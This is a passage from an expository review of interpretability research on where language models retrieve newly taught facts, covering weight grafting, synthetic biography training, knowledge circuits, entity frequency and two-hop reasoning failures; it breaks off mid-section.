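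Nief, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, directly tested where four small open models retrieve fine-tuned facts. They found retrieval both at the entity's name and at the end of the prompt, and the balance between the two depends on the model.

### Why copying activations does not settle the question

Researchers usually locate a fact with activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another. Here, a researcher would run the prompt through the fine-tuned model, save the vector at the word "with" after some layer, and insert it at the same place in the pretrained model. If the pretrained model then names the right co-star, the saved vector contained the fact.

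But the result does not show how the fact got there. If the co-star is in the residual stream after layer 12, that layer may have retrieved it, or attention may have copied it from "Reeves" in layer 8 and later layers passed it along. The patch works equally well in both cases. Patching at an earlier layer can instead overwrite information at "with" that later attention needs to select what to collect from "Reeves".

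Copying the output of a single block doesn't fully solve this either, because that output depends on the block's input as well as its weights, and in the fine-tuned run the input may already contain the fact. To find out whether a component retrieves the fact, a researcher has to keep its input the same and change only what it does with that input, which is why Nief and colleagues swap weights instead of vectors.

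### Grafting weights one token at a time

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) had earlier moved weights between models in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They searched a model fine-tuned on a task for a small set of weights that accounted for its performance. Copying about 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model recovered more than 95% of that performance. They used the same copied weights at every token of the input, so the experiment could not show at which word the new weights mattered.

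Dynamic weight grafting makes the choice separately for each token. Let $\theta_c^{\text{PRE}}$ be the weights of component $c$ before fine-tuning and $\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}$ its weights afterwards. A mask $\gamma_c(t)$ is 1 if component $c$ should use the fine-tuned weights at token $t$, and 0 if not. The model then processes token $t$ with

$$\theta_c(t) = \gamma_c(t)\,\theta_c^{\text{SFT}} + \big(1-\gamma_c(t)\big)\,\theta_c^{\text{PRE}}$$

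The mask is always 0 or 1, so the formula selects one set of weights and never blends them. What makes the method work is the way attention uses earlier tokens. Each token $j$ leaves behind a key $k_j$, which later tokens match against, and a value $v_j$, which is the content they can read. Token $t$ forms a query $q_t$, and an attention head of dimension $d$ computes

$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

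The procedure is then as follows.

1. The researchers fine-tune a model and keep both versions of its weights.
2. They choose the tokens, and if they like the components, that will use the fine-tuned version.
3. They process the prompt one token at a time, loading the chosen weights for each token before it passes through the layers.
4. They store each token's keys and values, computed with whichever weights that token used. Later tokens read these stored vectors and never recompute them.
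5. After the last token, they check which next token the model predicts.

If only "Keanu Reeves" gets fine-tuned weights, the pretrained weights do all the computation at the last token, "with", but the keys and values they read from the name come from the fine-tuned model. A correct answer must then depend on something the fine-tuned weights added at the name. If only "with" gets fine-tuned weights, they read the pretrained representation of "Keanu Reeves", so anything new must come from the computation at "with". Both setups leave the residual stream intact.

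### The film datasets

Nief and colleagues made three datasets of 1,000 film records each. Each record contains two actors, a film title, a main character, a release year, a genre, a city and the box-office earnings. In one record, Robson Green and Paige Turco star in *Philosophy of the Perfect Writing*, a 2018 drama set in South Paigeland. The actors are real, but a random name generator supplied the title and the city.

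| Dataset | Actors | Films | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake films, real actors | Real, with Wikipedia pages | Invented | A new fact about a name it may already know |
| Fake films, fake actors | Invented | Invented | A fact about a taught entity |
| Real films, real actors, shuffled | Real | Real | A false pairing in place of the true one |

The team inserted the records into sentence templates. Some templates resemble the opening of an encyclopedia article about the film, and others are single sentences or question-answer pairs. They then trained GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion), Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion) and Gemma 1.1 (2.2 billion) for ten epochs with ordinary next-token prediction. The Gemma version had already been through chat training, so for that model "pretrained" means only "before the film data".

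One test prompt is written like a headline, "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". The other asks who starred in a movie alongside Keanu Reeves and begins the answer with "An actor named". Neither mentions the film, so the first actor is the entity and the co-star is the attribute. The question is very close to one of the training templates, so the experiment tests recall in a familiar form and provides little evidence about whether the model can use the fact elsewhere.

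Nief and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. They chose this top-5 accuracy because a name can begin with different tokens (R, Rob or Robert) and because the model sometimes gives a word such as "the" a higher probability. The standard is generous, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the right token was the model's top prediction.

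### Two pathways

The table shows the main grafting schemes on the headline prompt, with F for fine-tuned weights and P for pretrained ones.

| Scheme | Keanu Reeves | starred in a movie | with | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | F | P | P | Partial in some cases, and GPT-2 XL seems to have the strongest effect |
| Last token only | P | P | F | 53% in Gemma, with a similar pattern in Llama; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
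| Name and last token | F | P | F | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four |
| Everything except name and last token | P | F | P | Near zero in all four |
| Everything except last token | F | F | P | Near zero in Gemma, Llama and Pythia; much higher in GPT-2 XL |

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the entity's name and the prompt's last token recovers almost all of what the model learned, while using them only at the other tokens recovers none of it. Nief and colleagues call the contribution of the name's tokens the enrichment pathway and that of the last token the recall pathway. The model needs at least one of these pathways to retrieve the fact.

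When neither pathway was available, the models behaved as if they had never been trained on the data. In one such run, GPT-2 XL's most probable continuations were "her" (3.7%), "John" (1.8%) and "Jason" (1.7%). The prompt's wording makes a reference to a person likely, so the model predicts common first names, much as Phi-2 gave a typical height for an invented mountain.

In the recall pathway, the model retrieves the fact at the end of the prompt. When Gemma's pretrained weights, which contain nothing about the new film, process "Keanu Reeves" and its fine-tuned weights process the last token, "with", the right co-star is still among the top five predictions about half the time. The name's vectors only have to identify the actor, because the fine-tuned weights at the last token can supply the co-star. A correct answer about a taught entity is therefore weak evidence that the model has gathered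 facts at the entity's name.

How well the enrichment pathway works by itself is less clear. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, accuracy was near zero when the name and every other token except the last used fine-tuned weights. An enriched name was evidently not enough for these models to answer dependably, at least when the words after it also used fine-tuned weights. Only GPT-2 XL could make good use of the information from earlier positions when its last token used pretrained weights. Nief and colleagues suspect that tokens between the name and the end can extract the fact from the enriched name and pass it on, but they did not test this.

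The difference between the models has no single obvious cause. Nief and colleagues suggest that Gemma and Llama have more expressive attention mechanisms, which are better at recovering facts at the end of the prompt. The models also differ in training data, activation functions and normalisation. Depth may matter too, since GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 32, while Gemma has 18 and Llama 16. More layers give a model more opportunities to add facts at the name and then move them. Size is an unlikely explanation, because Llama and GPT-2 XL have similar numbers of parameters but differ in where they retrieve facts.

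Two further tests checked whether the pattern depends on the headline's wording. The headline ends in "with", which is part of the relation, so the recall pathway might have been tied to that preposition rather than to the final position. The question prompt ends in "named", and the results were similar. The second test used a prompt that includes the film's title. Using the fine-tuned weights at the title alone did not recover the co-star, but in all four models, using them at both the title and the last token worked better than using them at the last token alone. Adding the title to the actor's name helped GPT-2 XL, made almost no difference in Llama and Pythia, and hurt Gemma. The film can apparently serve as a second entity that carries part of the fact, but how much it helps varies a lot.

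### What counts as a correct answer

Top-5 accuracy makes both pathways look more capable than they would be in use. In one sampled Gemma run with fine-tuned weights only at the last token, the model gave "John" a probability of 90% and "Uta", the first name of the correct co-star, 0.8%. This counted as a success because "Uta" ranked fifth. In a run with fine-tuned weights only at the name, the correct "Robert" also counted as a success, ranking fourth at 1.6% behind "a" (37%), "an" (15%) and "the" (9%).

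In these cases, something in the grafted weights raised the right token's rank, since the pretrained model almost never ranks it so high among thousands of possible tokens. But a user would have received the wrong actor or no actor at all. When the team repeated the analysis with top-1, top-10 and top-100 accuracy, the overall pattern stayed the same, though each pathway alone was weaker at the stricter settings.

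There is also a bias in the other direction, because a grafted model combines two sets of weights that never ran together in training, which may disturb the computation. Nief and colleagues noticed that grafting sometimes shifts most of the probability to words like "the" or to punctuation, perhaps because mixing informed and uninformed features leaves the model uncertain. A failed graft is therefore harder to interpret than a successful one, since it may mean either that the fact is absent or that the two sets of weights don't work together.

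### Invented actors and real ones

Nief and colleagues were surprised to find similar results for real actors, invented actors, and the shuffled pairings, which required the model to replace what it knew about a film's cast. If models needed an established representation of a person before they could attach a fact to the name, the results for invented actors should have been different. For example, the model might have relied on the last token, because there is nothing at an invented actor's name to enrich.

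This is the closest available test comparing invented names with known ones. Its results match what Zhao and colleagues found for fictional entities, and they also show that recall depends on the same positions in the prompt for both kinds of name.

However, the real and invented actors in this comparison may not have differed much in how familiar they were to the model. The real actors came from a list of people with Wikipedia pages, which includes Patrick Dempsey but also much less famous performers, and a model with one or two billion parameters may not know many facts about all of them. The invented names came from a name generator, so they probably consist of familiar first names and surnames.

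More importantly, the experiment compares a new fact about a known name with a new fact about an invented name. The model learned both through fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't compare either with a fact from pretraining. And because the prompts ask for only one attribute, they can't show whether the model also retrieves others at the name. After fine-tuning, the model may still retrieve Patrick Dempsey's real career along with the invented film at his name, but only the film at an invented actor's name. The top-5 score would be the same in both cases.

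### How the last token finds the fact

Nief and colleagues then looked inside the recall pathway to find out which components do the work. An attention block's heads each produce a mixture $z_t$ of the values they read, as in the formula above. The block joins the results of its $H$ heads and multiplies them by an output matrix $O$ before adding them to the residual stream:

$$a_t = \left[z_t^{1}; \dots; z_t^{H}\right] O$$

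Queries and keys determine which tokens an attention head reads, and values determine what it reads from them. The output matrix determines what form the result takes when it reaches the rest of the network, including the MLP block (which Nief and colleagues call the feedforward network).

Fine-tuning could change any of these, sometimes in ways unrelated to particular actors. For example, a model trained on thousands of film sentences also learns to answer such prompts with a co-star's name. To separate this general skill from specific facts, the team trained two versions of each model. The *relation model* saw every pair of actors in both orders ("Tom Cruise ... Josh Hartnett" and "Josh Hartnett ... Tom Cruise"), while the *task model* saw only one order. Models generally fail to recall a pair in an order they were not trained on, so the task model could handle the type of sentence but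 could not complete a prompt that began with the actor who came second in training.

The first experiment started with the task model and replaced parts of it at the last token with the relation model's weights. In Gemma and Llama, replacing the MLP blocks and attention's output matrix worked nearly as well as replacing the MLP blocks and all of attention. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the output matrix and replacing only the MLP blocks lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The parts of attention that determine which tokens are read hardly mattered once both models had learned the same kind of sentence.

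The second experiment combined weights from three models. It started with the pretrained model, which had not been trained on the film data. At the last token, it swapped in the task model's attention weights, along with the relation model's output matrix and MLP blocks in the final half of the layers. At the actor's name, it swapped in weights only from the task model. This hybrid recovered much of the fine-tuned performance, but only when the task model's attention weights were used at the name.

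Together, the experiments suggest that in Gemma and Llama, attention trained on the general task first puts the name's tokens into a form that attention at the last token can read. Attention at the last token then collects information about who the actor is. The output matrix turns this information into a signal that the late MLP blocks can use, and those blocks make the co-star's name more likely. Nief and colleagues did not examine what the matrices and MLP blocks contain, so these roles are inferred from the effect of each replacement.

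The task model's training data included both names together, but in the opposite order. Its attention weights at "Josh Hartnett" may therefore contain information about that name, as well as the general ability to process sentences about films. A task model trained on entirely different actors would be a cleaner control.

The sequence need not conflict with Geva and colleagues' finding that disabling attention harmed the recall of pretraining facts more than disabling MLP blocks did, because the two experiments test different things. Disabling a block tests whether the model needs it to work at all, and without attention the last token gets no information about which actor the prompt names. Grafting tests which weights have to change for the model to acquire a new fact. Attention can be indispensable in both cases even if the new fact is stored mostly in the output matrix and the MLP blocks.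 The output matrix is also part of the attention block, so its importance fits the earlier finding that some heads link names to attributes through their own weights.

GPT-2 XL and Pythia had such weak recall pathways that this analysis mainly describes Gemma and Llama. Nobody has traced the enrichment pathway, the more interesting one for taught entities, to components in the same way. Grafting at the name replaces the weights of every layer at every token of the name, so the result does not show whether the early MLP blocks add the fact, as they do for pretraining facts in GPT-2.

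### Ordinary articles and gentler training

Templates repeat the same sentence with different names, which may encourage a model to learn a shortcut. Nief and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, each with five versions rephrased by a language model. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first entity and the last token again recovered almost the full performance, while using them everywhere else gave the same results as the pretrained model. Either position alone recovered less than it had with the templates, so they reported top-50 accuracy alongside top-5.

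This is useful evidence that the two positions matter outside templated text, but it comes from one model and 20 films. Some facts about the films may have been public before release and been in Gemma's pretraining data. Articles also mention people in varying orders, which affects what a model learns from them.

The results also depend on the strength of the training. The main runs trained the models hard enough that they forgot other things. In a gentler version, the team cut the learning rate tenfold, removed weight decay (a pressure that keeps weights small) and added 10,000 examples from general web text and film reviews. Gemma showed a similar pattern, but with weaker results for each pathway alone. Part of the redundancy between the pathways may therefore come from heavy training on a small dataset, which could store the same fact in several places in the weights. Like the gentler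 version, synthetic document fine-tuning mixes in ordinary web pages, but it uses far more varied documents per claim, so we can't predict from the film experiments how strong each pathway would be after it.

### The missing comparison with pretraining

None of these experiments applies grafting to a fact learned in pretraining. Grafting needs one set of weights with the fact and one without it, and an ordinary pretrained model comes with only one set. If a model's developers saved checkpoints during pretraining, researchers could pick a fact the model learned between two of them and graft the later weights onto the earlier ones at the name or at the last token. The checkpoints would differ in many other ways, however, so the results would be harder to interpret than those from a model fine-tuned on films.

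Without that, the closest comparison is across studies. Nief and colleagues found the strongest enrichment of fine-tuned facts in GPT-2 XL, one of the models in which Geva and colleagues observed enrichment of pretraining facts. This is consistent with a shared mechanism. But blocking attention from the last token to the name, as Geva and colleagues did, would disable both the enrichment and recall pathways, since the recall pathway also has to read the name. Their work also leaves room for recall of pretraining facts at the last token, because some extraction still occurred when the name's vectors were not yet enriched.

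The four models are also small by current standards, and Nief and colleagues report no error bars, so modest differences between models or datasets may be noise. They note that larger models may retrieve fine-tuned facts differently. Their prompts only test facts that the model can supply in one step, at the end. Where the model retrieves a fact matters more when it has to use that fact earlier, in further reasoning.

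## What makes the name itself come to carry the facts?

The film experiments showed that where a model retrieves a taught fact depends partly on the model, but the training text matters too. A model can learn to reproduce a biography word for word without linking its facts to the person's name. Whether it makes the link depends largely on how the text presents those facts.

The clearest evidence comes from small models that researchers trained from scratch on text about invented people, which let them control every sentence in which a name appears. But these models start with no prior knowledge, whereas a pretrained model has already been trained on text about millions of people before it learns about a new one.

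### Reciting a biography without linking it to the name

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each person's biography had one sentence per attribute, and each sentence came from a pool of about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

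They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had seen the second half only in their biographies, so a correct answer had to draw on those.

When each person had only one biography, with its sentences always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. It also learned the fine-tuning questions almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of questions about held-out people correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came immediately after the name in the biographies; it got 33% of those correct. A 682-million-parameter model trained on the biographies for 1,350 passes did no better, whatever the fine-tuning settings.

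The training objective explains this failure. When the model has to predict Anya's employer, it has already read her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city alone almost always identify the person. The model can therefore predict the employer from the date and city while ignoring the name, but a question supplies only the name.

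Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by training a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's last layer, with a small adjustment to the token embeddings, to predict each attribute from different points in the biography. The earliest point is the word just before the first fact, such as "on" in "Anya Briar Forger was born on", where the model has seen nothing about the person except the name. The table compares the probe's accuracy at predicting the employer from this point (chance is about 1.5%) with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions about held-out people.

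| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly, all attributes | Employer readable before the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed sentence order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| One, shuffled once | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| One wording in five shuffled orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

In the first case, the employer could not be read out until the word directly before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. Shuffling the order of the facts removes the shortcut, because the name is then the only clue that always comes before the employer. Varying the wording but keeping the order fixed helped less, and hardly helped at all for the employer.

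Repeating the full name also worked. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced "she" with "Anya Briar Forger" in all five differently worded biographies, without shuffling the sentences, the accuracy of reading the employer from early in the biography rose from 5.5% to 98.1%.

Models can still learn some shortcuts from varied text. In one version, the birth date always came before the birth city, although the order of the sentence pairs varied. The probe predicted the birth city much more accurately after the model had seen the date, so the model had partly linked the city to the date instead of to the person.

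A second probe tried to read all six attributes at an end marker placed after a person's full name, with no other text in the input. Across versions of the data, its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. Neither probe examined the middle-layer vector at the name's last token, where Geva and colleagues found enrichment. The model may have gathered a fact that is readable at the end marker at the name itself, or retrieved it one token later, as in the recall pathway. These experiments show that the name alone is enough to retrieve the facts, which is a weaker claim than subject enrichment.

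### Help from other names and from questions

Facts about a person with only one biography can become retrievable if the model has trained on enough text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 invented "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and left the original group with one biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text instead of the celebrity biographies did not have this effect, so the additional text has to resemble the biographies.

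This matters for taught entities because a pretrained model has already been trained on varied texts about many real people, so it may attach facts to a new name more readily than a model trained from scratch on the same documents.

Mixing questions into the training can also make the name carry the facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch on all the biographies together with questions about half of the people, it answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography, with the facts in a fixed order. The learning curves show that the model first learned the facts about the first half from the questions, then learned those people's biographies, and only later could answer questions about the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to preparing for an exam by studying past exam questions.

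The same contrast appears in a pretrained model. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a March 2026 conference paper that was not peer reviewed, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B about 10,000 invented people, each with one biography that gave their attributes in a fixed order. They trained one version of the model on the biographies and then on questions about 5,000 of the people. They trained the other on both kinds of text mixed in random order. Both versions could recite the biographies with at least 97% accuracy. The table gives their accuracy on questions about the other 5,000 people, with the attributes in the order they appear in the biographies.

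| Attribute | Biographies first, then questions | Mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

After two-stage training, accuracy falls the further a fact appears from the name, except for blood type, which has few possible values and is easier to guess. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict a person's job from the model's states as it answered questions, then applied it to the states at the same point in a biography. In the two-stage model, the readout did much worse on the full biography than on questions. When the biography contained only the sentence about the job, the gap shrank to less than ten percentage points. So the two-stage model encodes the job differently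 after three sentences of other facts than after the name alone, though it can handle the question format. The mixed model's representations were more alike in the two cases.

Pretraining may not explain the difference between the 35.9% and the 9.7% of the model trained from scratch, because the number of people and the attributes also differ. Zhang and colleagues also tested a Pythia model, which is pretrained too but reached only 10.5% with two-stage training (48.9% with mixed training), so pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee that a model attaches a biography to a name.

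### Attention to the name comes first

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the process over time in models trained from scratch. They built a similar set of biographies, by default of 64,000 people, and removed the obstacles to linking facts with names by using the full name in every sentence and changing the wording and order each time a person came up. The model has eight layers and 44 million parameters. For each person, they set aside five of the 25 templates per attribute for testing, so the test sentences were always ones the model had not seen about that person.

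They measured the model's loss on the attribute values and compared it with the loss of an ideal model that knows which values are possible but nothing about any individual. If attribute $k$ has $N_k$ equally likely values, that baseline is

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \ln N_k$$

A major has 100 possible values, so its term in the baseline is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A loss below the baseline means the model has learned something about particular people. Learning went through three stages.

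1. The model quickly learns which values are common, for example that a university name follows "received their education in". Its loss drops to the baseline.
2. The loss stays at the baseline. This plateau lasts almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. The loss falls below the baseline as the model links individuals to their attributes.

During the plateau, the model's attention changes even though its performance doesn't improve. When it predicts an attribute, it at first attends mostly to the words that indicate the type of fact, but its attention to the name grows over the plateau. To test whether this change allows learning to proceed, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model, saved it at several stages, and then trained a second model from scratch while forcing it to use the first one's attention patterns. The later in the plateau the patterns came from, the faster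 the second model learned, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training, when attention was on the type of fact, were worse than those of an untrained model.

Zucchet and colleagues explain this by how training corrections travel through the network. When the model mispredicts Anya's employer, the error passes back from that position to earlier tokens along the attention connections. If attention points to the name, the correction reaches the MLP blocks that process the name, which can then store the fact there. Otherwise, it is spread over irrelevant words. The forced-attention experiment is causal evidence that attention patterns control the speed of learning. But the claim that attention to names in particular matters rests on observed attention weights, which, as the team acknowledges, can be high without having any effect.

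The plateau is shorter when some people appear in the training data more often than others. The researchers sampled the $i$-th person with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ makes everyone equally frequent. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateaus, whatever the size of the population. Once the model has learned from a few frequent people to attend to names, it can use the same attention patterns for everyone else. This partly explains the celebrity effect. It also suggests that a pretrained model should not have to repeat the plateau for each entity it is taught.

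### A wrong guess has to be unlearned

In the third stage, as soon as the model starts to learn individual facts, its loss on 16,000 people it has never read about rises above the baseline, which means it makes confident wrong guesses about them. If it gave the correct major of one of these people a probability of 0.1%, the loss on that major would be 6.9, compared with 4.6 if it spread its probability evenly across all majors. The model is still less confident about unseen people than about those it has seen.

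When the model starts learning about a new person, it is therefore in a worse position than if it knew nothing. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people, it learned very little about them in the first few hundred steps, while its knowledge of earlier people deteriorated quickly. It learned about the new people only with longer training. Attention patterns hardly changed throughout. The researchers reproduced this behaviour in a toy network with one hidden layer and no attention, which had to match random vectors to one of 30 answers. They conclude that the slow part is writing new entries into the MLP blocks, while the attention that retrieves them is already in place.

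Facts were easier to add to names that had already appeared in training. In another run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the others, and after training the model got about 50% of the less frequent people's attributes right. Further training on those people raised this to nearly 70% without the quick deterioration. This suggests that adding facts about a real but obscure person is easier than adding facts about an invented one. But the model had already learned half of the facts, so some of the gain may come from facts that were almost retrievable before the further training.

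### How circuits change in pretrained models

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar sequence in four models that already had ordinary pretraining and had at most 1.3 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. They continued pretraining on invented biographies, in which some people appeared once and others up to 27 times. At each checkpoint they extracted a knowledge circuit, the part of the network that accounts for most of the model's recall of the new facts.

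They treat attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes in a graph and the connections between them as edges. For each edge $e$, they estimate how much the answer would change if the signal along it came from a different prompt, and call the result its importance $S(e)$. The circuit consists of the most important edges, from 8,000 in GPT-2 Small to 50,000 in the two largest models, enough to keep more than 70% of the full model's performance. To measure how concentrated a circuit is, they compute

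$$P(e) = \frac{|S(e)|}{\sum_{e'} |S(e')|}, \qquad H = -\sum_e P(e)\ln P(e)$$

Four equally important edges have an entropy $H$ of 1.39. If one of them had 97% of the importance and the others 1% each, the entropy would be 0.17.

The entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turning point after seven epochs in GPT-2 Small, four in GPT-2 Medium and one in each of the larger models. Before the turning point, the GPT-2 models gained mover heads, mainly in the middle and deeper layers. These heads carry information from the name to the end of the prompt. Afterward, the circuits' structure stayed much the same while recall improved quickly. In GPT-2 Small, circuits with the later structure ended up performing 54% better on average than circuits with the earlier structure.

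Ou and colleagues conclude that a model first develops the extraction step in its deeper layers and then enriches the names in its lower layers. The early development of extraction fits what Zucchet and colleagues saw in models trained from scratch. The later enrichment is an inference, because Ou and colleagues tracked the answer's rank at the last token of the prompt, not at the name. It is also surprising that GPT-2 would need to develop extraction, since Geva and colleagues found it working in a larger GPT-2 for facts from pretraining. Perhaps the early changes adapt existing heads to the biographies' sentences, and the larger models need less of this adaptation.

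The study also compared two kinds of new knowledge. Relevant new knowledge adds to what the model already has facts about, for example with a new relation, while completely new knowledge concerns things it has no facts about. At every stage, both the circuits and the whole network ranked the answer's first token among the top ten more often for relevant new knowledge. Ou and colleagues attribute this to the existing knowledge but did not test how it helps. Perhaps the model already has a distinctive vector for a known name, so training only has to connect another fact to it, whereas for an unknown name training also has to make the vector distinctive.

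Zhao and colleagues found no such advantage for real entities over invented ones, but their real entities were obscure and their datasets had far more text per fact. By contrast, many names in this study appeared only a few times. Prior knowledge may help when a name is rare in the training data and stop helping when training repeats each fact often enough.

### Counting how often a name appears

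Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted synthetic facts into the training data of a large language model. According to Zucchet and colleagues, each encounter with a fact slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it, and this gain gradually faded if the fact did not appear again. A fact becomes retrievable when the gains accumulate faster than they fade.

Measuring exposure in natural text is harder, because a document can refer to the Buffalo Bills as "the team" or just "Buffalo". Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated every English Wikipedia article with the entities it mentions, including indirect mentions such as pronouns. They trained 12 models of up to one billion parameters from scratch on these articles and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure entities. The best predictor of accuracy was the number of passages that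 mention both the entity and the answer, ahead of the number of passages about the entity alone and the entity's Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on facts whose entity and answer appear together in at least 100 passages.

Among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, the ones the model answered correctly also had a larger share of passages that explicitly name both the entity and the answer. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li replaced pronouns with full names. Between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, the largest model lost 5.2% of its most frequent facts and learned 8% of the rarest, so frequency isn't the whole explanation.

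In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) identify a real entity's frequency in the original pretraining data as the strongest predictor of whether a pretrained model learns updates about it. They chose 100 people and places, half frequent and half infrequent, and used LoRA to train OLMo 7B and two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles that mention them. They asked the models ten questions per entity and counted an entity as acquired once average recall on its questions reached 60%. Frequent entities repeatedly crossed that threshold and fell back below it, while most infrequent ones never reached it.

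Frequency had a smaller effect on average recall gains than on how many entities reached the 60% threshold. At the best checkpoint, OLMo's recall had risen by 7 percentage points for frequent entities and 9 for infrequent ones, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama's by 12 and 11. The infrequent entities started with lower recall, so similar gains left more of them below 60%. Even the infrequent entities appear in at least 1,000 documents of OLMo's pretraining data, so the study provides little evidence about names the model has never seen.

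Longer training did not help. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model for 100 epochs on just the 100 main articles, recall peaked at 37 to 38% in epochs 3 to 5, then fell to between 20 and 23%, even though loss on the articles kept falling or stayed low. Their figures for the individual groups imply that recall was about 30% before this training, so the model ended up worse than it began. Each article had only one wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models also memorised text but could not retrieve its facts under that condition. Rewriting the articles, as EntiGraph and Active Reading do, might have changed how recall developed, but the study did not test this.

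## Why can a model recite a taught fact but not reason with it?

A model that correctly answers a direct question about a taught fact can still fail when a longer question needs that fact as an intermediate step. Zhao and colleagues found that such reasoning problems were difficult for their models whatever the training format. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a model's internal vectors at the entity's name often corrected such failures. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies a simpler failure, in which a model completes one wording of a request but not another. Changing the vector at the last position of the prompt repaired this failure, while changing the vector at the name did nothing.

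### Questions that need two taught facts

Dai and colleagues took their facts from STaRK, a public knowledge base that records links between entities. They used its biomedical part, STaRK-Prime, and its academic part, STaRK-MAG. They turned each link into a short question with a short answer, fine-tuned models on these pairs, and tested them with two kinds of question that combine facts.

| Task | Facts in the training data | Test question | Answer |
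|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | The gene IGFBP3 is active in the embryo; the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3 | Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo? | Mecasermin |
| Intersection | The protein ALB carries the drug acitretin; ALB carries propiolactone; acitretin can cause tinnitus | What gene or protein is a carrier for both acitretin and propiolactone? | ALB |

IGFBP3 does not appear in the chaining question, so the model has to find this bridge entity from the first fact (the first hop) and then use it to look up the second fact.

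Before any fine-tuning, the team asked six base models 1,000 of the training questions from each part. The models answered 3.8 to 4.9% correctly on STaRK-Prime and 5.0 to 6.0% on STaRK-MAG, and larger models did no better. These scores suggest that almost all the facts were new to the models, although many of the names, such as "embryo", were familiar. But a question about which gene is active in the embryo has many true answers, so a low score on such questions shows only that the models don't give the one in the database.

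In the main experiment, each model learned 1,000 facts through LoRA over 50 epochs. Qwen2.5 7B then recalled 99.6% of the STaRK-Prime facts but answered only 12.4% of the chaining questions correctly. It answered 77.4% of the intersection questions correctly, but these are a weaker test because a model can get the right answer by recalling only one of the two facts. For example, the answer to one question about two drugs is ALB, which is also the answer to the training question about each drug.

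Neither model size nor the number of new facts explains the failure. Across the six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, chaining accuracy on STaRK-Prime ranged from 7.8 to 18.2%. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy stayed between 8 and 18% whether the team taught 100 facts or 10,000.

The team also ran separate trainings that taught only the facts behind a single question, to see when the model could answer it. With LoRA, Qwen2.5 1.5B could recall the facts after 11 epochs on average. In the runs where it learned to answer the chaining question reliably, it took 17 epochs to do so, and by the end of training it answered only 33% of the chaining questions. When all of the weights were trained, it could recall the facts by epoch 2 and its final chaining score rose to 59%, but the two small Llama models did not benefit (30 and 32%). Dai and colleagues call this difference between recall and use, in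 both accuracy and time, the knowing-using gap.

### Copying a vector into another layer

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) had already tried a related repair on two-hop questions. It proposed that a model may find the bridge entity so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. Feeding a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer. Dai and colleagues turned this into a systematic scan, which they call self-patching. Here is how it works for the embryo question in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers.

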